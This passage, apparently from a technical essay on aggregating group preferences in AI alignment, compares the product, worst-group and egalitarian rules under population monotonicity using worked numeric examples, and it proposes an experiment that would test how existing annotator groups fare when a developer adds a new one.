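Their procedure also differs from the Nash solution because it scores statements one at a time. Suppose a constitution has room for two statements, and a group's utility is the sum of its agreement rates. Two groups agree with the first statement at rates of 1 and 0.2, with the second at 0.2 and 1, and with the third and fourth at 0.5 each. The third and fourth statements score 0.25 each, and the first and second score 0.2 each. The procedure therefore picks the third and fourth, which give each group a utility of 1, although the first and second would give each group 1.2.

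A good reason to accept this loss is that a public constitution should perhaps exclude any principle that 80 percent of a group rejects, even if that group likes another principle enough to compensate. The score protects each group against such principles, but it does not let the groups trade concessions.

### Choosing between two statements

Suppose groups A and B agree with statement X at rates of 0.9 and 0.4, and with statement Y at rates of 0.35 and 0.9. The developer will use one of the two statements. The product rule selects X because the product of the rates is 0.36 for X and 0.315 for Y. The worst-group rule also selects X because the lowest rate is 0.4 for X and 0.35 for Y.

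Group C then joins and agrees with X at a rate of 0.1 and with Y at 0.8. The product of the groups' rates is now 0.036 for X and 0.252 for Y, and the lowest rate is 0.1 for X and 0.35 for Y, so both rules switch to Y. Group B's rate rises from 0.4 to 0.9, although C brought no new options.

Maximizing the average rate leads to the same switch. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports conditions under which the best single policy for several types of user maximizes their average reward, but notes that developers often lack the information about annotators that this rule needs.

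Under the product rule, B can benefit without a newcomer. If Polis divides B into two groups with identical rates, the products become 0.144 for X and 0.284 for Y, so Y wins. The worst-group rule still selects X.

A developer could also use X for part of the training and Y for the rest. Huang and colleagues mention a similar option, keeping all the statements and using the higher-scoring ones more often. If each group's utility is its average rate, these mixtures work like lotteries. The table compares the rates each rule produces with the levels two of the bargaining solutions assign.

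| Rule | A and B before | A, B and C after |
|---|---|---|
| Product or worst-group rule, one statement | (0.90, 0.40) | (0.35, 0.90, 0.80) |
| Nash, best mixture | (0.67, 0.61) | (0.37, 0.88, 0.77) |
| Worst-group rule, best mixture | (0.64, 0.64) | (0.55, 0.72, 0.55) |
| Egalitarian levels | (0.64, 0.64) | (0.55, 0.55, 0.55) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky levels | (0.64, 0.64) | (0.58, 0.58, 0.51) |

The worst-group rule and the egalitarian solution use the same mixtures, and X's share falls from 52 to 36 percent when C joins. The egalitarian level falls from about 0.64 to 0.55, as population monotonicity requires. But B's actual rate rises from about 0.64 to 0.72, because the new mixture contains more of the statement B prefers. A method therefore satisfies the axiom only if it sets levels as the bargaining rule does and treats anything above them as a surplus that it does not guarantee.

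Applying population monotonicity to the actual rates would leave C with no influence. Using more of X helps A, and using more of Y helps B, so only the original mixture ensures that neither gains. That mixture gives C a rate of 0.43, however strongly C objects to X. For a model that everyone shares, applying the axiom to guaranteed minimums is more reasonable than applying it to everything a group receives.

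### Testing the effect of a new group

No study seems to have tested how existing groups fare when a developer adds another. The experiments in *Maximin Relative Improvement* and *MaxMin-RLHF* use two groups each, and Polis identified only two groups in Collective Constitutional AI. An efficient method can violate population monotonicity only when there are at least two existing groups, so a test needs at least three groups in total.

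The closest evidence comes from Chakraborty and colleagues, who varied the groups' relative sizes and pooled everyone's choices to train a single reward model. As the minority grew from a tenth of the majority's size to equal size, the model's accuracy fell from 72 to 67 percent for the majority and rose from 42 to 70 percent for the minority. This experiment measures the effect of more people joining an existing group.

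*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained on five versions of a dataset, each using a different rule to resolve disagreements between raters. A test of population monotonicity would keep the rule fixed and change the groups. The developer would train one model for groups A and B and another for A, B and C, then ask members of A and B who had not supplied training data to rate both models.

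The test should record both the levels the method guarantees and the ratings the groups give. The most useful results would be the largest gain by any incumbent, the smallest fraction of its earlier utility that any incumbent kept, and the difference between the incumbents' losses. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they measured how well two models reflected the opinions of different political groups. Their publicly sourced constitution lowered every group's score by 2 to 3 percentage points.

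A third model, trained on C's data but with C given no weight in choosing the policy, would help to explain any gain. If B gained under this model too, better estimates of B's preferences could be the cause. If B gained only when C was given weight, the rule itself would be responsible. The developer would also have to use the same opinion groups, baseline and reward constants for all three models.

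Such a test would need more data than the earlier experiments used. If win rates are near 50 percent, it would need roughly 1,600 independent prompts per model for each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two models at the usual 5 percent significance level.
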